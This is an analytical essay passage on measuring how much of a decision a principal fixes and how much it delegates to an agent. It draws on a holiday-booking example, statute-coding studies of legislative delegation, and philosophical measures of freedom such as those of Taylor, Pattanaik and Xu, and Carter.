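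This is the formula that the 2023 theorem allows, except for its sign, with the distance between the two reference values as the unit. Suppose the traveller could expect 85 points without an agent and 25 from a trip chosen at random. If the agent books Lisbon in a holiday week, for 80 points, the severity is (85 − 80)/(85 − 25), or about 8%. The orthogonal value depends on the programming language, as the program-length weights did. One could devise a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological.

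### What the principal stands to lose

Utility can measure how much the principal could lose through the choices an instruction leaves to the agent. After "Lisbon", the best remaining trip is worth 100 points and the worst 80, so the traveller can lose up to 20 points through the agent's choice. If the traveller doesn't care about the ten hotel lamps, control over them adds nothing to the possible loss, but the power to take out a ruinous loan, worth −10,000 points, raises that loss above 10,000. The calculation covers only what this agent could do, so a disaster it couldn't cause has no effect.

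The possible loss differs from the expected loss. If the agent picks the week at random, the traveller loses five points on average compared with always getting a quiet week. If the agent knows the traveller's tastes and wants to satisfy them, the traveller loses nothing, although the agent has just as much freedom.

Bits and value can still constrain each other, though neither replaces the other. In Marklund and colleagues' theorem on proxy rewards, a higher value threshold raises the minimum number of bits the designer must convey.

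We also can't use utility to divide a result between two parties, because the traveller's points and the agency's have no common unit. We could convert both to money, but €50 may matter much more to one than to the other.

A small loss also doesn't mean that the principal decided. A traveller who says only "book me a holiday" to an agent that knows their tastes perfectly may get exactly the trip they would have chosen, and so lose nothing, even though the agent chose the city, the week and the hotel. A traveller who doesn't mind which hotel they stay in also loses nothing when the agent picks the one that pays it a commission.

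## Fixed conventions and comparisons that need no single measure

The arguments so far do not single out one outcome space or reference distribution, and the traveller's preferences do not determine the weights either. Someone who still wants an answer can fix a convention and apply it to every case, as map-makers did when they agreed to measure longitude from Greenwich. Or they can make only the comparisons that hold under every convention. Political scientists have used conventions for decades to measure how much of a policy legislatures settle and how much they leave to government agencies.

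### Counting the provisions of a statute

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. Their delegation ratio is the fraction of a law's provisions that give the executive authority to decide something. They also listed 14 kinds of constraint that a law can place on this authority, such as time limits, reporting duties and public hearings. If a law has delegation ratio r and contains m of the 14 kinds, then

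$$\text{discretion}=r-r\cdot\frac{m}{14}$$

A law that delegates in every provision without constraint scores 1, and one that delegates nothing scores 0. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gives agencies less discretion when the president belongs to the opposing party.

The unit of this measure is the provision, so the score depends on how drafters and coders divide a text. An invented ferry law, for example, has four provisions. The first requires ferries to have a licence. The second has the ministry set the fares and safety rules and report to parliament every year. The third fines operators without a licence €5,000, or €10,000 for a second offence. The fourth brings the law into effect in January. One of the four provisions delegates, and the law has one kind of constraint, so its discretion is 1/4 × 13/14, or 23%.

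| Version of the ferry law | Delegation ratio | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Four provisions | 1/4 | 23% |
| Fares and safety rules in separate provisions | 2/5 | 37% |
| First and second offences in separate provisions | 1/5 | 19% |

The ministry has the same powers in all three versions. A drafter could bring the ratio as close to 1 as they liked by splitting only the provisions that delegate.

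Fabio Franchino adapted the method to the European Union, with 12 kinds of constraint, and counted whole articles. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, used his coding scheme to train a program to find delegation. For the training data they divided 158 EU laws into articles and sub-articles, which gave 8,417 provisions. Of these, 15.4% delegated to member states and 6.3% to the European Commission. According to their *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning*, both figures are lower than Franchino's because of the finer division. If one paragraph in a five-paragraph article delegates, Franchino counts the whole article as delegating, while they count one provision in five. To measure delegation in all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017, they returned to whole articles, which they thought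 made laws from different periods easier to compare.

*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* uses a much coarser unit, the whole law, and reports that more than 99% of major US laws passed between 1947 and 2016 delegate to federal agencies. A count with so little variation can't show which laws delegate more, so finer units are worth the extra work.

### Counting words

John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler unit, the length of a statute. In *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking*, a chapter of their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, they argue that specific statutes limit what officials can do, while vague ones give officials a larger part in making policy. Specific statutes tend to be longer, so length can serve as a proxy for how much a statute limits officials.

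Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, had already tried this on the laws about Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) that 48 US states passed in 1995 and 1996. An Alaskan bill of just over 600 words required the state's health department to set up at least two pilot projects in managed care and left nearly everything else to the department. A Massachusetts bill on the same subject used more than 3,000 words and specified whom to enrol, when to refuse people and where to put clinics.

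As discussed earlier, message length is a poor measure of an instruction because polite phrases can double it. Legislative drafting habits cause a similar problem when measuring the length of laws. To change one sentence of an old law, some states pass the entire law again, while others pass only the change. Huber and colleagues therefore counted only new words. They left out Virginia because it passed several near-copies of the same bill and they couldn't get an accurate count.

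The results ranged from 216 new words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California, which passes many Medicaid laws for individual counties. These counts are useful for testing whether control rises and falls with political conditions, but their ratio doesn't measure how much more tightly California controlled its agencies. States wrote more when the governor faced a legislature united in opposition, and less when the legislature could easily veto an agency's rules later. Since a longer law might simply cover more policy, the researchers adjusted for each state's Medicaid spending per person.

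Such comparisons are less reliable between countries. In *Law and the Construction of Policy*, the political scientist Edward Page studies 1,150 laws from five countries. He points out that Swedish courts interpret a statute using the reports and debates that preceded it, so a Swedish law can be short without leaving the missing details to officials. French authorities can make regulations without a statute expressly granting them the power, so a count of delegating provisions would miss part of what a French law leaves to them. Page argues that much of the detail in a law reflects conventions that legislators hardly control. If so, the absence of that detail is not a decision to delegate.

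### What the validity tests check

Huber and colleagues tested their measure mainly by reading dozens of bills and judging that the longer ones gave more precise instructions. They also found a correlation of 0.83 between new words and all enacted words, so the two counts mostly agree, but both could be high because a law lists many powers rather than many limits.

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli had a more definite target, reproducing Franchino's coding. They measured their program's performance by F1, which combines the fraction of flagged provisions that delegate with the fraction of delegating provisions that the program flags. The program scored 0.73 out of a possible 1 for delegation to member states and 0.75 for delegation to the Commission, higher than four other standard methods. A version trained on only 10% of the hand-coded provisions was still good enough to replicate one of the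 original study's main findings.

Two further checks are weaker. The hand-coded laws end in 1993, so Anastasopoulos and Bertelli looked for a sudden jump in the program's estimated probabilities at that date, which might mean that it was misclassifying newer laws. But by their stated criterion, the check fails only if the jump is more than 1, which is impossible because probabilities range from 0 to 1. They also compared laws that amend earlier laws with laws that don't. The program's confidence was about the same for both, at 0.81 for delegation to member states, but this doesn't show that its classifications were correct.

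More recent programs analyze grammar. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, parse each sentence of US state laws to find who receives a power and what they may do with it. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) apply extraction rules to EU laws in *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*. These methods may follow a convention more accurately than a tired human coder. But even programs that matched Franchino's coding perfectly would give different percentages depending on whether they counted articles or sub-articles, and no test of accuracy would show which percentage was right.

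A legislature can use such a number to tell whether it is delegating more than it did ten years ago, provided its drafting habits haven't changed, but not to conclude that it settled 77% of the ferry law. The number would also become less reliable if anyone had a reason to influence it. For example, if parliament ruled that no law could score above 30%, the ministry's drafters could comply by putting fares and safety rules back into one provision.

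### Counting what users leave to AI

Anthropic's 2026 study of coding sessions also uses a convention, because it counts whatever a language model listed as a decision. On average, people made 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. If those averages hold in a session where the model lists equal numbers of each, the person made 45% of all the decisions. If the model lists nine execution decisions for every planning decision, the person's share is 25%. The study avoids some of this difficulty by reporting the two kinds separately.

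Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studies a related question using a different unit. He asks how much the company that trained a model has settled before its customer gives any instruction. He wrote 20 business scenarios, each with two possible recommendations. He ran a model repeatedly on neutral wording to get the probability of each recommendation, and used these probabilities as the reference distribution. He then changed the context, for example by describing a crisis, to see whether the recommendation would reverse.

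Park measures the distance from the reference distribution by relative entropy. If a model recommends one option 90% of the time, bringing it to even odds takes 0.74 bits. At 99% it takes 2.3 bits, and at 99.9% about 4. He compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after the training that gives a model its values, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid.

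So some of what a customer appears to delegate to the model was never the customer's to decide. Park's convention is clear enough for others to repeat, but the figures cover 20 scenarios with exactly two options each, and they depend on which wording counts as neutral.

### Comparisons that hold on every distribution

A principal may not need a number to compare two instructions. "Lisbon in week 3" seems to fix more than "Lisbon", and we can prove that this holds under every reference distribution.

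Let A and B be acceptable sets on the same list of outcomes. Then A weighs no more than B under all distributions exactly when B contains A:

$$P(A)\le P(B)\ \text{for every } P\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A\subseteq B$$

If B contains A, then B weighs at least as much as A under any distribution, because the rest of B can't have negative weight. If B doesn't contain A, some outcome is in A but not in B, and a distribution that puts all its weight on that outcome gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. If zero weights aren't allowed, a distribution can put 99% on that outcome and spread the rest over the others, so that A weighs at least 99% and B at most 1%.

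An instruction has more specification bits when the trips it allows have less total weight, so "Lisbon in week 3" has at least as many bits as "Lisbon" under every distribution, and strictly more if every trip has some weight. "Lisbon" and "week 3" can't be ranked without choosing a distribution, because each allows trips that the other forbids. "Week 3" is more restrictive if the distribution comes from an agency that sends nearly everyone to Lisbon, and "Lisbon" is more restrictive if the agency books nearly every trip in week 3.

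The ranking also holds for the share fixed when the booking is the same. The total bits for Lisbon in week 3 don't depend on what the traveller said, so the instruction with more specification bits also has the larger share. With two different bookings, the totals can differ and the order may reverse. Suppose one traveller says "Lisbon in the first four weeks" and gets week 3, while another says only "Lisbon" and gets week 7. If the agency rarely books Lisbon outside week 7, the second traveller's share is close to 1, because week 7 has almost all the weight of "Lisbon". The first traveller's share can be much smaller, even though that instruction is narrower.

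Containment is also less sensitive to the grid than any number is. "Lisbon in week 3" stays inside "Lisbon" if trips are split by hotel or new cities are added, because the first instruction logically implies the second. But some containments depend on the list. If every beach city on the agency's list is in Europe, "somewhere with a beach" lies inside "somewhere in Europe", but it no longer does if the agency adds Miami.

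Containment leaves most pairs of sets unranked. If we choose two sets at random from the 64 trips, the chance that one contains the other is about 1 in 50 million. Real instructions are not random, and a second instruction often just adds a condition to the first, so containment can rank the two. But it can't rank the Medicaid bills from Alaska and Massachusetts, because the longer bill is not the shorter one with conditions added, and the two apply to different agencies. Huber and colleagues needed a convention to compare them.

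Containment can still help check a convention. Suppose parliament rewrites the ferry law so that one provision lets the ministry set fares of up to €10 and another lets it set the safety rules. The ministry now has fewer options than when it could charge anything. Yet the split raises the delegation ratio to 2/5, and measured discretion rises from 23% to 37%, or to 34% if coders treat the cap as a second kind of constraint. A measure based on counting provisions can thus rise after a change that reduced discretion on every reference distribution. Specification bits never show more discretion after options are removed, whichever distribution we use to calculate them.

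### Distributions that differ by a limited factor

Requiring agreement among all distributions gives a vote to some absurd ones, such as a distribution that puts 99% on a single trip. We can ask for less. Suppose two distributions P and Q never differ by more than a factor k on any outcome, so that P(x) is always between Q(x)/k and k times Q(x). Adding up these inequalities over the acceptable set gives

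$$\frac{Q(A)}{k}\le P(A)\le k\,Q(A)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the specification bits under P and Q differ by at most log₂ k. The earlier example of an agent that books Lisbon half the time reaches this limit. Each Lisbon trip has a weight of 1/16, which is four times its equal weight of 1/64, and no other trip's weight changes by as large a factor. The limit with k = 4 is therefore two bits, and "Lisbon" falls by exactly that much, from three bits to one.

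One instruction can lose up to log₂ k bits while another gains as many, so a gap of more than 2 log₂ k bits cannot be reversed. With equal weights, "Lisbon in week 7" has six bits and "in the first four weeks" has one. Neither instruction's set of outcomes contains the other's, but the gap of five bits is larger than four, so the first instruction fixes more under every distribution within a factor of 4 of equal weights. "Lisbon" and "week 3" have three bits each, so this bound does not rank them.

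When results are large, people can disagree more about the reference distribution and still rank the results in the same order. Suppose two people use language models to weight texts of 1,000 tokens, and the models' probabilities for each token differ by at most 10%. Their probabilities for a whole text can differ by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, but that is only about 138 bits. If one instruction has 2,000 bits for the first person and another has 1,000, the second person will rank them in the same order. For the same reason, a universal prior's constant mattered little for million-bit results.

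Small results are much less stable. If each trip's weight can range from half to double its equal weight, the traveller's share of the Lisbon booking can range from 31% to 71%. Halving the weight of week 3 and doubling the weights of the other Lisbon weeks gives 31%, and doing the reverse gives 71%.

The factor has to hold only for the coarse cells needed to express the instructions. Comparing "Lisbon" with "Portugal" requires only that people roughly agree about cities, even if they disagree greatly about hotels. Calculating the share also requires agreement about the cell that occurred, in all the detail the grid records.

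None of this determines what k should be. The traveller and the agency could each write down weights and compare them, and for an ordinary holiday they might well agree within a factor of 10. But if one of them gives zero weight to a trip that the other considers possible, no finite k will work.

### Most rearrangements of the weights

We can also require a comparison to hold for most distributions instead of all of them, if "most" can be defined. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where they defined an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure takes the best the agent can do from its present state under each reward function, then averages over a distribution of reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between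 two permanent resting places scores 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

But a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the maximum score. As with the traveller's share, choosing a suitable distribution can produce nearly any answer. Turner and colleagues therefore considered all the ways of permuting the states in a distribution, so that the rewards one state would have had go to another. They proved that, for any distribution, if the options from one state include a copy of the options from a second state, at least as many permutations give the first state the higher score as give it to the second.

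The same reasoning works for instructions. Suppose three trips have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order, and we compare an instruction that allows only the first trip with one that allows either of the other two. The weights can be assigned in six ways. The first trip has more weight than the other two combined in the two assignments that give it 0.6, and less in the remaining four.

If A has fewer outcomes than B, then A is lighter than B in at least as many arrangements as it is heavier. In any arrangement where A is heavier, swapping the weights of the outcomes that are only in A with those of equally many outcomes that are only in B makes B heavier. Different starting arrangements lead to different results, so at least as many arrangements favour B as favour A.

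This ranks "Lisbon", with eight trips, as more restrictive than "week 3 or 4", with 16. But the ranking now depends on the number of outcomes, and therefore on the grid. If we list hotels, and Lisbon has 57 of them while each other city has one, "Lisbon" covers 456 of 512 outcomes and "week 3 or 4" covers 128, so "week 3 or 4" becomes the more restrictive. "Lisbon" and "week 3" are exactly tied on the original grid, since every arrangement that favours one has a counterpart that favours the other.

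"Most" also counts every arrangement equally. That makes sense for Turner and colleagues, who wanted to reason about agents whose goals nobody knows yet. It makes less sense for a traveller who knows that Lisbon is a more common destination than Osaka, and so has little reason to care what would happen if the two cities' weights were swapped.

### Albania and Britain

Philosophers and economists have had a similar argument about whether we can measure freedom. An instruction leaves the agent a set of permitted outcomes, just as a legal system leaves a citizen a set of permitted actions, so a measure of either set is easy to adapt to the other.

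In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Only a minority of people in Britain worshipped in public, while most Londoners had to stop at traffic lights every day. Taylor argued that if freedom depends only on how many acts the state restricts, Albania might be the freer country. He thought this absurd, because freedom to worship matters far more than freedom to drive through a junction without stopping. On his view, we can't say how free people are without judging which actions are significant.

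A delegation ratio has the same fault, because it gives as much weight to a provision that lets the ministry choose the colour of ferry tickets as to one that lets it decide who gets a licence. Specification bits with equal weights are no better, because equal weights ignore what people care about.

Containment avoids the absurd verdict only because it doesn't rank Albania and Britain at all. Albania forbade worship that Britain allowed, and Britain forbade some driving that Albania allowed, so neither country's set of permitted acts contains the other's. A method that can't rank these two countries is too cautious for most purposes. It also couldn't rank an agent that may choose any ticket colour against one that may take out a loan in the traveller's name.

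### From containment to counting

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed what someone has to believe in order to rank menus by counting options. They proposed three axioms:

- Two menus with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

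They proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that counts options. By the first axiom, {Lisbon} ranks equally with {Athens}. Adding Porto to both makes {Lisbon, Porto} rank equally with {Athens, Porto}. In the same way, {Porto} ranks equally with {Osaka}, and adding Athens to both makes {Athens, Porto} rank equally with {Athens, Osaka}. So {Lisbon, Porto} ranks equally with {Athens, Osaka}, and similar steps show that any two menus of the same size rank equally. The second and third axioms then put larger menus above smaller ones.

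Containment satisfies the second and third axioms but not the first, since it can't rank {Lisbon} against {Athens}. So does any reference distribution that gives every outcome some weight, unless the weights are equal, in which case it satisfies the first too. The first axiom is plausible for freedom, because someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is. For delegation, it means that "Lisbon in week 3" fixes as much as "Osaka in week 5", even for an agent that books one every day and has never booked the other.

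Counting options also gives odd results when they are nearly identical, as Pattanaik and Xu recognised. Suppose one menu offers a blue plane or a red plane to Lisbon, and another offers Lisbon or Athens. The axioms rank the two menus equally because each has two options, though the second offers a much more substantial choice. The third axiom seems to be at fault, because adding a red plane gives more extra choice to someone who had only a train than to someone who already had a blue plane.

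We could count similar options as one. But then we have to decide how similar they must be, which is the choice of partition again. We could instead keep all the options and give similar ones less weight, which is a choice of reference distribution.

### A physical unit

The philosopher Ian Carter defended a fixed unit in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom is valuable partly because we don't know what we will want later, so a measure of it shouldn't depend on how much we value particular actions now. He proposed measuring actions by their extent in space and time. If we divide both into equal units, a long walk covers more units than a short one, and two planes that differ only in colour offer nearly the same movements.

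This is also a reply to Taylor. States can restrict much more than traffic and religion. Albania's government prevented a great many other actions, including most foreign travel, so a full count of movements would probably rank Britain as freer without judging how important worship is.

A physical unit has an advantage over counting provisions, because nobody can change the result by redrafting a text. It also helps answer the objection that we can always divide an action further. If we keep halving the size of every unit, the number of units in each region grows, but the fraction of the whole that a region occupies approaches a fixed value. The number of specification bits is the logarithm of such a fraction, so it does too. Carter's approach could therefore give an instruction a stable number of bits, but not a stable share of the total, since the total number of bits still grows with each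 halving.

Physical extent is also a strange guide to what an agent controls. Signing a loan takes a few finger movements, while rearranging the hotel furniture takes an afternoon. Carter could reply that the loan later stops the traveller from doing many other things, and that these should count too. That seems right, but then someone has to predict everything that would follow from the loan, and from its absence, before measuring anything.

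Carter's reason for ignoring present values is weaker for a principal than for a citizen. A constitution has to serve people whose wishes nobody can foresee, but a traveller booking a holiday for next month usually knows whether the city or the week matters more. The traveller would do better to specify that one than to ask which takes more bits to specify. If both matter, saying "Lisbon in week 3" keeps more of the decision than naming only the city or only the week, and the traveller doesn't need to choose a unit to know that.
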